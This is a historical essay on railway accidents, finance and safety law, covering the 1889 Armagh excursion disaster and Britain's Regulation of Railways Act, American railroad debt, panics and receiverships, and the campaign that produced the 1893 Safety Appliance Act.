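The accident that prompted these questions happened on one of that company's lines. About 940 people, roughly two-thirds of them children, had set out from Armagh on a Sunday-school excursion to the seaside at Warrenpoint. The fullest account is the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, by the inspector Major-General Charles Hutchinson.

The single line climbed for about three miles outside the town, at gradients as steep as 1 in 75. The driver had never driven a train on this route. He had expected 13 vehicles and had 15, and he told the station-master that this was too many. But he declined the offer of a push from the engine of the next train. At about 10.33 his train stalled some 200 yards from the summit.

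James Elliott, the company clerk in charge of the excursion, decided to take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. The train had a continuous vacuum brake, but not an automatic one. The engine applied the brakes by drawing air out of a pipe, so disconnecting the pipe released them. Once the crew divided the train, only a hand brake in the rear van and some stones under the wheels held the ten vehicles on the slope.

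As the driver tried to start, the front part of the train rolled back about a foot and nudged the rear part. The leading vehicle of the rear part rode over its stone, the wheels behind crushed their stones, and the rear part's ten vehicles began to run back towards Armagh. The guard and two passengers struggled with the hand brake but couldn't tighten it any further.

Meanwhile the 10.35 passenger train had left Armagh. The company kept trains apart by time on this line, and its rules required ten minutes between passenger trains. This one left more than twenty minutes after the excursion. The driver saw the runaway carriages about 500 yards away and had slowed to about 5 miles an hour when they hit his engine at about 40. The collision happened at the top of a 46-foot embankment and wrecked the last three vehicles of the excursion. Staff had locked many of the carriage doors before departure,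 which probably stopped some passengers from jumping out while the carriages were still moving slowly.

Hutchinson repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train. The hand brake held all ten vehicles without stones behind the van, even when the front part bumped them. He concluded that, in the accident, either the guard had not fully applied the brake or passengers in the van had tampered with it. He blamed Elliott most, for dividing the train without testing the brake, and noted that waiting for the next engine to help would have caused little delay. He also considered what equipment would have made these mistakes less deadly.

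| What went wrong | Device | Probable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engine stalled | None of the three | A second engine would have got the train over the summit |
| The rear vehicles lost their brakes when the crew divided the train | Automatic continuous brake | The brakes would have held the vehicles, despite the nudge |
| The next train set off up the occupied line | Block working | It would have been standing at Armagh, and the collision would have been less violent |
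| The second train broke apart in the collision and rolled back | Automatic continuous brake | Both parts would have stopped by themselves; in the event, the crew stopped them with hand brakes |

The automatic brake mattered most, and interlocking would not have prevented the accident. In 1878 another of the company's trains had come apart, and the two parts had collided. Hutchinson investigated that accident too, and told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake, but kept it for another eleven years.

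The best figure for the Armagh death toll is 80, though sources differ. Two days after the accident, a telegram in the Waikato Times' *The Railway Disaster* reported 74 deaths. On 8 July, Hutchinson counted 78 "up to the present time" and listed the victims by name. Lurgan Ancestry's *The Armagh Rail Disaster of 1889* gives 80, as do most modern accounts; two of the injured may have died after Hutchinson's count. Freewheeling's *We've Seen This Before*, a blog post that uses the railways as a warning about AI, puts the toll at 88, "mostly children", but it cites no source, and only 22 of the 78 people on Hutchinson's list were aged 15 or under.

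### The Regulation of Railways Act

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, introduced a Bill on 15 July that also covered safer couplings and the replacement of dangerous level crossings with bridges. Eight days later, according to Hansard, he reported "very large and persistent opposition". He withdrew the Bill and introduced a shorter one, which became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision.

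The clauses he dropped included the one on couplings. Several MPs regretted this because men were still dying between the buffers of goods wagons. One of these MPs blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. The Act therefore did much more for passengers than for the workers who coupled trains.

The new law let the Board order a company to do three things by a fixed date: adopt block working on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and use continuous brakes on its passenger trains. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour told the House of Lords that a brake had to act instantly, apply itself if its mechanism came apart, work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be durable and easy to maintain. Companies could choose any make that met these conditions. This went a long way towards meeting Brunner's objection, but it did not guarantee that one company's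 brakes would work with another's.

The Act also let companies pay for the work by issuing new debentures (bonds secured on the railway), up to an amount set by the Board. These could rank equally with existing debentures or ahead of them, so existing lenders could lose priority for repayment. The Earl of Morley called this a very strong power and presumed that only "extremely poor and small railways" would need it. The clause shows that Parliament expected a shortage of capital to delay safety equipment on some lines. It is not evidence that money was short at Armagh, where the company had also shown poor judgement about brakes.

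### How much the law added

The historian Jack Simmons judged that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking ceased in Britain once the companies had complied with the law's brake clause. This is fairly good evidence that the law worked, because the clause addressed that kind of accident.

Passenger death rates are a cruder test. British railways carried 796 million passengers in 1890 (Ville 2004, *Transport*), so the 80 deaths at Armagh alone amount to about one for every ten million journeys in a year. Freewheeling claims that in 1901 the railway killed nobody for the first time. That cannot be true of railway workers, but if it is true of passengers in train accidents, their death rate fell from at least one in ten million to zero. However, this compares a terrible year with an exceptionally good one. The three devices also could not have prevented most accidents. Of 16 accidents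 at sidings in 1888, Hicks Beach attributed three to the lack of absolute block working and two to the lack of an efficient continuous brake.

Three-fifths of English passenger stock already had automatic brakes before the Act let the Board order companies to fit them. Published reports probably contributed to this progress, as did the companies' own interest in avoiding collisions. But not all of it was voluntary, because the Board also put pressure on companies through its power over new lines and by obstructing their Bills. The Act made the most difference on old lines and among companies that had held out, such as the Great Northern of Ireland, where publicity had failed for at least eleven years.

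The inspectors' reports also allowed Parliament to legislate quickly. In the first days, according to The Spectator, railway officials said that the couplings had broken, while independent witnesses said that the crew had uncoupled the carriages. Hutchinson's inquiry took less than a month and established that the witnesses were right. Parliament also had remedies available, because the inspectors had been recommending the same three for decades and several brakes already in regular use met the Act's conditions.

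## United States, 1850–1897: bonds, land grants and three panics

American railroads borrowed most of the money they built with, so a bad year could put a whole company under court control. In Britain, a shareholder who couldn't pay the calls on his shares could lose them, but the railway usually carried on. Railroad debt contributed to financial panics in 1857, 1873 and 1893, and in the last of these the courts took charge of about a quarter of American railway mileage.

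### Why the railroads borrowed

Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the railroad building boom of the 1870s and 1880s because stock markets were still small, according to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. Schiffman (2001), in *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929*, adds that shares were very expensive to sell and that debt gave investors some protection against managers they couldn't watch. A bondholder in London knew at once if his interest hadn't arrived, while a shareholder had to trust the managers' account of the profits, which was sometimes false. The managers of the Baltimore & Ohio and the Santa Fe hid their railroads' poor finances for years, according to Lubben (2004), in *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory*.

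State laws may also have contributed to the shift to bonds. Some stopped a company from selling new shares below face value, so it couldn't raise money from people who thought its $100 share was worth $40. It could still sell a $1,000 bond for $800. Lubben mentions this explanation but thinks the reasons for the shift remain unclear.

Many of the buyers were European. British investors may at times have owned as much as a quarter of American railroad capital, and still owned about 15 per cent just before the First World War.

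Railroads look less indebted on their books than Ahamed's figure implies. Schiffman calculates that long-term debt was 50.9 per cent of their combined debt and share capital in 1890. But Ahamed describes how companies paid for new construction, whereas the books record shares at face value, including many that railroads had issued for little or no cash.

The table shows how debt could turn a modest fall in traffic into a default. The last column shows the same railroad with two-thirds of its debt replaced by shares. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

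| | Good year | Bad year | Bad year with less debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1,000 | 850 | 850 |
| Running costs | 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Left for interest | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| Interest due | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Result | 100 left over | 20 short | 180 left over |

Revenue falls by 15 per cent but running costs fall by only 5 per cent. The railroad still covers its running costs, but what is left isn't enough to pay its lenders. With less debt, it would only have had to cut its dividend.

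### Land grants and federal loans

Congress began giving public land for railroads in 1850, and over the next two decades it gave about 130 million acres. A company usually received alternate square-mile blocks on either side of its line. The government kept the blocks in between and hoped to sell them for more once the trains were running. The company could sell its land to settlers or borrow against it. Federal land grants helped build less than a tenth of American railroad mileage, but that included most of the long lines to the Pacific.

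The first transcontinental line also had federal loans. Under Acts of 1862 and 1864, the Union Pacific built west from Nebraska and the Central Pacific built east from California. For each mile they finished, the government lent them bonds that they could sell for cash, worth $16,000 on level ground and up to $48,000 in the mountains. From 1864 the companies could also sell an equal amount of their own bonds, which had to be repaid before the government's loan, so taxpayers took more risk than private lenders.

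The loans, including those for connecting lines, came to about $65 million, and the government eventually got most of the money back with interest. But because it lent by the mile, the companies had reason to build quickly and little reason to choose the shortest route.

### Crédit Mobilier

The people who controlled a railroad could make money from building it even if it never paid a dividend. They set up their own construction company and, as directors of the railroad, gave it the building contract at a generous price. The railroad paid with cash, bonds and shares. The construction company built the line for less and distributed the difference to its owners.

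Crédit Mobilier of America did this for the Union Pacific in the 1860s. Oakes Ames, one of its leading figures and a congressman from Massachusetts, sold its shares to other members of Congress for less than they were worth. Newspapers exposed the sales in 1872, and the House censured Ames and one other member in 1873. A congressional committee put the construction profits at about $44 million with the securities counted at face value, or about $23 million at their market prices. The economic historian Robert Fogel later estimated the profits at between $13 million and $16.5 million.

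Some profit was reasonable, because the builders risked being left with unsaleable securities from an unfinished railroad. The arrangement also helped a company avoid the rule about face value, since a contractor could accept a $100 share as payment for $40 of work. But nobody independent negotiated the railroad's price. Lubben quotes a historian who wrote in 1938 that fraudulent construction companies had built most of the great American railroads. That sounds too sweeping, but Crédit Mobilier was certainly not the only one of its kind.

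The inflated price also left the railroad with more debt. If a line costs $6 million to build and the insiders charge $10 million in bonds at 6 per cent, the railroad owes $600,000 a year in interest instead of $360,000. The insiders had less reason than a long-term owner to care whether the line would have enough traffic or whether light construction would make it dangerous later.

### 1857 and 1873

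The American rail network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 30,000 in 1860. In August 1857 the New York office of the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company, which had lent heavily to railroads, stopped paying its creditors. Depositors at other banks panicked, and by October the New York banks had stopped exchanging their notes for gold. Several large railroads, including the Illinois Central, could not pay their debts. The best series on American bond defaults starts only in 1866, so it is hard to say how widespread the defaults were.

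After the Civil War the railroads expanded even faster, from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. Ahamed reports that annual spending on construction peaked at $400 million, nearly 5 per cent of GDP. Companies duplicated each other's routes and built through sparsely populated country. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

Jay Cooke, the best-known banker in the country, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, which was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. The railroad had an enormous land grant but no federal loan. Cooke had sold $2 billion of government bonds directly to the public during the Civil War, and he expected to sell railroad bonds the same way. But the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 had disrupted European markets, and the Rothschilds would lend to American railroads only if the US government guaranteed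 the bonds. By the beginning of 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of the track.

Cooke kept the work going with money from his own bank. His depositors could ask for it back at any time, but the railroad could not repay it for years. On 18 September 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days.

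Lubben reports that 89 railroads eventually defaulted. In *Corporate Bond Default Risk* (2010), the economists Giesecke, Longstaff and two colleagues calculated default rates from lists of bonds in a business newspaper of the time. They found that companies defaulted on 14.3 per cent of corporate bonds by face value in 1873, 16.3 per cent in 1874 and 5.3 per cent in 1875. The three-year total, about 36 per cent, is nearly three times that of the worst three years of the Great Depression. The figures cover all companies outside finance, but nearly all of those with bonds on the lists were railroads. In a rough calculation, the economists assume that lenders lost about half of their investment when a company defaulted.

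### 1893

Two more waves of building followed, from 1879 to 1883 and from 1886 to 1892, and by 1890 the country had more than 160,000 miles of line. Much of the later building added capacity where railroads already ran, and the resulting rate wars left companies with little money to pay interest on their debt.

The Philadelphia and Reading went into receivership in February 1893. The Erie, the Santa Fe, the Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific, which had already failed once in the 1870s, followed by the end of the year. Courts took over more than 27,000 miles of railroad in 1893, according to Daggett (1908). The business weekly Bradstreet's put the total in receivership that December at 24 per cent of the country's mileage, including companies still in receivership from earlier years. Lubben counts 126 failed railroads by June 1894, which together had a quarter of all railroad capital.

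Lenders probably suffered more in the 1870s, since Giesecke and colleagues found that the default waves of the 1880s and 1890s were less severe. But railroads were much larger by 1893, and some of the country's biggest systems failed within months of each other.

### How insolvent railroads kept running

A railroad is worth very little in pieces. If each creditor had seized the track in his own county, nobody could have run a train the length of the line. In an 1884 case involving the Wabash railroad, the judge said that without further spending, the creditors would own only "a streak of iron-rust on the prairie". The federal bankruptcy laws of the period were no help, because Congress repeatedly passed and repealed them and had designed them mainly for small businesses.

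Federal courts used receivership instead. Once a judge appointed a receiver, usually at a creditor's request, creditors could no longer seize the railroad's property. The receiver could also stop paying interest and get out of expensive leases. If he needed cash, he could sell receiver's certificates, which were new loans that the court allowed to rank ahead of the existing bonds, so people would lend even to an insolvent railroad. Because upkeep now came before interest, receivership partly reversed the pressure to put off repairs.

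Meanwhile, committees of bondholders drew up a plan to exchange the old bonds for new ones that cost the railroad less. The court eventually sold the line to a new company, which issued the new bonds. Dissenting investors could hold up the plan, so judges set a low price at which the others could buy them out.

The receiver was usually an insider from the failed company. A study of 150 receiverships between 1870 and 1898, which Giesecke and colleagues cite, found that insiders ran 138 of them. In the Wabash case, the group around the financier Jay Gould knew the railroad but had also run it into insolvency. The group asked for the receivership before the company had defaulted and got the appointment.

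### Morgan's reorganisations

In the 1890s bankers took over much of this work, above all J. P. Morgan, who reorganised several of the largest failed railroads. Schiffman cites a study of 57 receiverships between 1884 and 1899, in which the new companies' fixed charges were 35 per cent lower than the old ones'. In the example above, a cut of that size would reduce the interest from 300 to 195, so the railroad would have 85 left over in the bad year instead of being 20 short.

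Nearly half the reduction in bonds came from swapping them for income bonds, on which the company owed interest only if it earned enough to pay it. This made another default less likely in the short run. But unpaid interest often accumulated, and the company had to pay it off before paying any dividend. After a bad spell, shareholders could wait years for one. Few people wanted to buy new shares in such a company, so it usually borrowed again when it needed money.

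The bankers also wanted control, and in more than half of the decade's reorganisations they set up a voting trust, in which three to five trustees, typically the bankers' representatives, voted on behalf of all the shareholders. The trust usually lasted five years or until the company paid a dividend, and a banker often kept a seat on the board afterwards. Morgan and his rivals used these positions to merge railroads and to buy stakes in competing ones, partly to stop the rate wars. By 1906 seven groups controlled two-thirds of American mileage and 85 per cent of railroad revenue.

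Lubben doubts that these reorganisations worked, though historians and lawyers have often admired them. He looked at how the largest American railroads at the turn of the century fared after the First World War. About half had gone into receivership between 1890 and the war, and these were about two and a half times as likely as the others to fail after it. Morgan's involvement made little difference. The comparison doesn't prove that receivership did any harm, because weak railroads were more likely to need it. But most of the companies that had been through it still had too much debt to survive another severe depression.

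### Did the transcontinental lines come too early?

The historian Richard White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the country didn't need most of its transcontinental lines when they were built. Traffic across the West was too light to support them, and they paid a steamship company to keep its rates up. The promoters profited from construction contracts and share dealing while the railroads went bankrupt. White thinks the harm to the public went far beyond the subsidies and included the corruption of politics, the settlers who failed on land too dry to farm, and the Native Americans who lost their land faster than they otherwise would have. He would have preferred the lines to be built later and more slowly, as demand grew.

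Economists have mostly asked instead how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. Fogel (1964) estimated the extra cost of moving goods by water and wagon. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated that farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value without railroads, because its owners could have reached fewer customers cheaply. They converted this into a loss of annual income. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, added the effect on production elsewhere in the economy.

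| Estimate | What it measures | Loss in 1890, as a share of national income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fogel | Extra resources spent on transport | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower value of farmland, as annual income | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Production lost as people and businesses crowd into fewer places | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same real wages | The same, plus production lost because fewer people live in the country | 26.7% |

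The last two figures depend on a gap between what goods were worth and what they cost to make. American manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. If a railroad lets a factory sell another $100 of goods, the economy gains about $20 on top of any saving in transport. Fogel assumed there was no such gap, so he could not have found this gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured the gap in manufacturing and assumed that farming had a similar one. Without that assumption, their largest figure falls to 16.5 per cent.

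The largest figure also depends on the American population of 1890 being 66 per cent smaller, mostly because far fewer immigrants would have come. The American economy would have been smaller without them, but many of the missing people would have lived and worked elsewhere. If the population stays the same, the loss of production is much smaller, but workers' living standards fall by about a third. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the actual effect would have been between these two cases.

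This is consistent with White's argument, because a country can gain a great deal from its railroads and still build some of them too soon. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figures for smaller networks are more relevant. They estimate that production in 1890 would have been 9.9 per cent lower if the country had stopped building railroads in 1870, but only 2.6 per cent lower if it had stopped in 1880, even though the network grew by about three-quarters in the 1880s. So the later lines added much less per mile, as White would expect, but 2.6 per cent of national income was still about $300 million a year.

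The evidence is better for some regions and lines. In the Midwest, railroads seem to have created their own traffic quickly. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) links at least a quarter of the growth in the region's cultivable land in the 1850s to the arrival of the railroad.

In a separate 1960 study, Fogel called the Union Pacific "premature", meaning that private investors would not have paid for it without help. But he estimated that in the 1870s it earned about 12 per cent a year on the money spent, and that the return to the economy as a whole was about 30 per cent. He based the 30 per cent figure largely on the rise in land values near the line, and it leaves out most of the harms White describes. But if it is roughly right, the Union Pacific was worth building at the time. White's case is stronger against the later lines built in the same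 thinly settled country.

### "Investors lost, but society won"

Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* sums up the railroad boom, and later booms in electricity and telecommunications, as "Investors lost, but society won." Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimates seem to support this for the railroads. They calculate that the railroads returned 3.5 per cent on their cost in 1890, while a typical American mortgage paid about 8 per cent. The return to the whole economy was 48 per cent by their estimate, so the railroads' owners and lenders received only 7 per cent of the benefit.

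The 48 per cent comes from the scenario with the much smaller population. Using the 5.5 per cent figure instead gives a return of about 17 per cent. Investors received roughly a fifth of that, which still leaves a large gain for everybody else. The calculation also relies on the costs in the railroads' own accounts, which deals like Crédit Mobilier's had inflated, so investors probably earned more than 3.5 per cent on the money actually spent on building.

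Returns also varied widely among investors. Insiders with construction contracts often made money on railroads that failed. In the reorganisations of the 1890s, shareholders usually had to put in more cash to keep their stake. Schiffman cites Daggett's calculation that in eight reorganisations, shareholders who did so and held their shares for six months earned an average annualised return of 107 per cent. The biggest losers were probably those who had bought when prices were highest and had no more money to put in.

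*Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) compared American bond crises from 1866 to 2010 with banking crises and found that bond defaults did far less damage to the rest of the economy. But in 1873 the crisis spread to the banks because Jay Cooke had put his depositors' money into a railroad. Many people who had never owned a railroad bond lost their jobs in the depression that followed.

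Kshirsagar thinks that railroads couldn't keep most of the gains because they charged by weight and distance, knew little about which farms were profitable, and would have found it hard to run farms themselves. He also credits federal regulation, though he admits it became effective only in the early twentieth century. The estimate that investors received 7 per cent is for 1890, so regulation can't explain much of it. Competition between railroads is a likelier explanation, at least on busy routes, and it came partly from the overbuilding that ruined many of their investors.

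## United States, 1865–1904: deaths at work and the Safety Appliance Act

Nobody knew how many workers died on American railroads until the Interstate Commerce Commission, a new federal regulator, published the first national figures for 1889. The companies reported that one employee in 375 had died at work that year. Among trainmen, one in 117 had died and one in 12 had been injured. The companies wrote these returns themselves, and Williams-Searle, in *Courting Risk* (1999), thinks they probably left out a great many injuries. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and power brakes. Working designs had existed since 1887, but the law did not take full effect until August 1900.

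### Why American lines were deadlier

Aldrich gives the following death rates for the two countries.

| Deaths per thousand workers a year | Britain, 1889 | America, 1889 | Britain, 1895 | America, 1895 | Britain, 1901 | America, 1901 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All railway workers | 1.14 | 2.67 | 0.95 | 2.31 | 0.89 | 2.50 |
| Trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 8.52 | 3.22 | 6.45 | 2.21 | 7.35 |
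| Trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Trainmen, braking | not given | 3.25 | not given | 2.44 | not given | 2.03 |

The British trainmen are guards, brakemen and shunters (workers who move cars in yards). "Braking" covers men who fell from cars or hit something overhead.

Aldrich's American coupling death rate for 1889, 1.73 per thousand trainmen, probably belongs to 1893. McDonald reports 310 coupling deaths among 179,636 trainmen in 1893, which gives the same rate, and his figures for 1895 and 1901 also match Aldrich's. If the 1889 date is wrong, the fall from 1.73 to 1.20 by 1895 took two years instead of six. Aldrich's first braking figure may also be misdated.

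Aldrich blames most of the difference on freight work, long distances and thin traffic, which forced American companies to economise on labour and capital. A signal cabin that cost $1,500 a year to staff and maintain added about 4 cents to the cost of each train on a line with a hundred trains a day, but more than a dollar on a line with four, and a long line needed many cabins. Companies put up few signals and laid light track, which led to more derailments and collisions.

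American coal mines were also more dangerous than British ones. In the early 1890s, between 2.5 and 3.3 of every thousand American miners died at work each year, compared with 1.6 in Britain. Aldrich gives a similar explanation, that American methods produced more coal per worker but at a higher risk. The price of capital may partly explain the difference on the railroads, since a company that pays more for capital will spend less on track.

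### The Janney coupler

Railroads kept the link-and-pin coupler because it was cheap and every other company used it. Eli Janney, a former Confederate officer who worked in a Virginia dry goods store and had no engineering training, patented its eventual replacement in 1873. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (2006), he got the idea by hooking his fingers together and whittled the first model with a penknife.

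The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested Janney's coupler in 1874 and within four years had fitted it to 152 passenger cars, but its 5,000 freight cars kept their link-and-pin couplers. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted Janney's coupler for passenger cars in 1876 and also did not change the couplers on its 13,697 freight cars.

Passenger cars seldom left their owner's tracks, whereas freight cars went wherever their loads were going. This probably explains most of the difference in how the companies treated them. But the new coupler also gave a smoother ride, which passengers would notice and perhaps pay for, while protecting brakemen brought in no revenue.

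### The trouble with converting alone

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers points out that a national coupler standard would have made it easier to exchange cars. But the companies had to agree on one first, and the Master Car Builders' Association, whose members designed, bought and repaired the companies' cars, had put off the question for years. In September 1885 it tested 42 couplers at Buffalo and chose 12 for trial in service. By the following June it had cut the list to seven.

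Even then, its committee doubted that a railroad would be justified in fitting any of them. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported in 1886 that the committee expected other companies to go on using different couplers, which would make the work more dangerous for trainmen. It therefore thought it safest to keep the old coupling for the time being.

That conclusion suited companies that didn't want to spend the money, but it may well have been right. If cars from all companies mix at random and a tenth of them have the new coupler, the chance that two cars meeting in a yard both have it is a tenth of a tenth, or 1 per cent.

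| Share of cars converted | Both couplers new | One new, one old | Both old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 25% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 68% | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Joining a new coupler to an old one was awkward, and the committee evidently thought it more dangerous than joining two old ones. The following figures assume that joining two new couplers carried no risk and that cars mixed at random. With a tenth of cars converted, total danger would be higher than with none converted if a mixed coupling were 6 per cent more dangerous than an old one. With half converted, a mixed coupling would have to be more than 50 per cent more dangerous, and with nine-tenths converted, more than five and a half times as dangerous. So the first companies to convert could easily make things worse, and most of the benefit came at the end. In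 practice, a company's cars were coupled to each other more often than to any other company's, but freight cars travelled enough for the problem to be serious.

Railroads also had too many coupler designs to choose from. By 1887 inventors had taken out more than 4,000 coupler patents, and a company that bought the wrong design would have to pay twice. The car builders adopted the Janney type as their standard that year but could only recommend it. In 1888 its manufacturer gave up part of the patent so that other firms could make compatible couplers. Even so, fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers in 1888, and in 1891 the railroads were still using 47 styles.

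### A brake for fifty cars

Westinghouse's air brake worked well on passenger trains, but freight trains were much longer. In 1885 the car builders and the managers in charge of locomotives invited inventors to bring fifty-car trains to Burlington, Iowa. The tests took three weeks in the summer of 1886 and three more in 1887. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa railroad commissioner who rode on the trains, describes the tests in *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (1903). He wrote it from memory and finished it at 79, so some of the details may be wrong.

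The driver applied the brakes by letting air out of the pipe at the front of the train, and the drop in pressure took several seconds to reach the back. The front cars slowed first, and the rear cars, still running freely, slammed into them. Coffin says the shock could wreck the rear cars. All the other state commissioners had left by the end of the second day.

No brake passed in either year. Westinghouse, who attended the 1887 trials, went back to Pittsburgh, set up fifty brakes in one of his shops and worked on them for about three months. In his new "quick-acting" brake, the valve on each car also let air out of the pipe, which passed the signal down the train much faster. That September, a fifty-car train running downhill into Burlington at 40 miles an hour stopped within 500 feet, with hardly a jolt.

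Managers also feared that a locomotive would pull fewer cars with the new, tighter couplers, because the slack in a link-and-pin train let it start one car at a time. In test runs across Iowa, the locomotive pulled just as many cars with the new couplers.

During the brake trials, Coffin overheard someone ask the committee's chairman, who worked for the Burlington railroad, why the companies were spending so much. The chairman replied that the public would soon make them equip all their cars, and that they wanted to know what it would be safe to buy. If Coffin remembered this correctly, companies that voluntarily fitted the equipment in the next few years may have done so partly because they expected a law.

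### Coffin's campaign

Coffin was a farmer and part-time preacher. Lane, in *Lorenzo Coffin and Railroad Safety*, dates his interest in the subject to 1874, when he saw a brakeman lose two fingers. When he joined the Iowa commission in 1883, it investigated serious accidents to passengers but ignored the deaths of trainmen, which its previous annual report had described as an inevitable part of the job.

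Iowa's railroads reported 101 deaths and 564 injuries among employees in 1888. Coupling caused 19 per cent of the deaths and 43 per cent of the injuries. Few other states had reliable figures, so Coffin tried to estimate a national total by scaling up Iowa's casualties in proportion to miles of track. A railroad official told him to use the number of locomotives instead, because eastern lines ran many more trains per mile. The resulting total was so large that he was afraid to publish it.

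When he gave some of his figures to a meeting of state commissioners in Washington, they insisted he was mistaken. The Kentucky commissioners then asked their own state's railroads and found that casualties were higher there than in Iowa. Federal statistics soon settled the matter. President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for a law in each of his annual messages from 1889 to 1892, and compared the trainmen's danger with that of soldiers in wartime.

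Several states already had coupler laws. New York required an approved safety coupler on every car built after 1 July 1886, Massachusetts and Michigan had similar rules, and Iowa passed a law that Coffin had drafted in 1890. But freight cars routinely crossed state lines, and McDonald notes that the state laws conflicted. For that reason, some people in the industry came to prefer a single federal rule.

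Accounts differ on how much the unions did. McDonald says they strongly supported safety laws, while Invention & Technology calls them "surprisingly passive" about couplers. The unions may have started slowly. The Order of Railway Conductors worked with Coffin for the Iowa law. He later persuaded the railroad brotherhoods, as the trainmen's unions were known, to endorse a federal law at their national conventions. The brotherhoods had more than 100,000 members in total.

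### Getting it through Congress

Most of the railroad presidents and managers who testified agreed that automatic couplers were desirable but objected to a law requiring them. Lobbyists said that the law would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt the industry, and Coffin himself later put the cost at $100 million or more. A trainman's death cost his employer perhaps $200. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a Senate committee that his company was fitting couplers and brakes as fast as it could and would finish before the bill's deadline. One senator was so impressed that he left without hearing the other side.

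Southern railroads were the most hostile to the bill. Its supporters used to great effect a circulating remark, which Coffin could not trace to anyone, that black workers were cheaper than automatic couplers. In the north, the Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged Coffin. Some northern companies had spent heavily on new equipment, but the work remained dangerous for their men because the companies still had to accept unequipped cars from other lines. Publicising this problem helped Coffin's case a good deal, because these companies stood to gain from a law that made the others catch up.

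The Senate passed the bill in February 1893 with only ten votes against. In the House, opponents tried to block it by prolonging debate through the night of 21 February, and read out telegrams from southern railroad workers who supposedly didn't want the law. Supporters replied with the brotherhoods' resolutions. Six days later the House passed the bill by 181 votes to 85, just over the two-thirds majority it needed under the rules for that day.

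Harrison signed the bill on 2 March, two days before he left office. Lane and Invention & Technology say he gave Coffin the pen, but Coffin understood that the pen had gone to the secretary of the Interstate Commerce Commission, whom the Massachusetts legislature thanked for getting the bill through. The usual story, in which Coffin defeats the railroads almost single-handed, probably gives him too much credit.

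### What the Act required

The law, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, gave the companies until 1 January 1898 to comply. After that date, every car in interstate traffic had to have couplers that joined automatically on impact and that men could uncouple without going between the cars. Every locomotive needed a power brake on its driving wheels, and every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without help from brakemen. The law did not require power brakes on every car, as it did couplers, because a railroad could group the braked cars at the front of a train and still get much of the benefit.

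Like the brake clause in the British Act of 1889, the Safety Appliance Act specified what the equipment had to do and let companies decide which make to buy. But it required a standard height for couplers, because two couplers can't engage if one is much higher than the other. The railroads' association had 90 days to propose the height, after which the Commission would set one. The association met the deadline, and the Commission adopted its proposal in June 1893.

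Under the act, a company owed $100 for each violation. If a worker injured by an illegal car sued, the company could not argue that he had known about the danger and accepted it. A railroad that had fitted enough of its own cars with brakes could refuse cars without them from other companies. This clause was cleverer than the fine, because the lines a company depended on could turn away its cars if it fell behind.

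### Five more years, please

By the middle of 1898, only 68 per cent of cars had safety couplers. The Act allowed the Commission to extend the deadline for good cause, and the Commission did so twice, by two years and then by seven months.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* attributes the delay to hard times, which left railroads unable to spare the cars that lacked the equipment. Coffin scorned this excuse. The Pennsylvania, which had promised to finish before the legal deadline, told the Commission that it had equipped about half its cars and asked for another five years. The first company on the petition was the Chicago and Alton, which had paid an 8 per cent dividend every year since 1888.

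Both explanations are probably partly true. Courts had taken over many railroads in 1893, and these companies were plausibly short of money for couplers. In their case, investors' losses did help to delay safety equipment. But the Alton did not have to pay a dividend, and could have spent some of that money on its cars. The Act let the Commission extend any carrier's deadline after a hearing, so the Commission could presumably have given insolvent lines more time than prosperous ones. There was still a practical argument for waiting, because a strict deadline would have taken a third of the country's freight cars out of service.

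### A hand crushed at Promontory

The Act took full effect on 1 August 1900. Four days later, at Promontory, Utah, a brakeman named Johnson on a Southern Pacific freight train was ordered to couple its locomotive to a dining car. The locomotive had a Janney coupler, and the dining car had a Miller hook, an older semi-automatic design. Both counted as automatic, but they would not join with each other on impact, so Johnson had to go between the locomotive and the car. The bumpers crushed his hand so badly that a surgeon had to amputate it.

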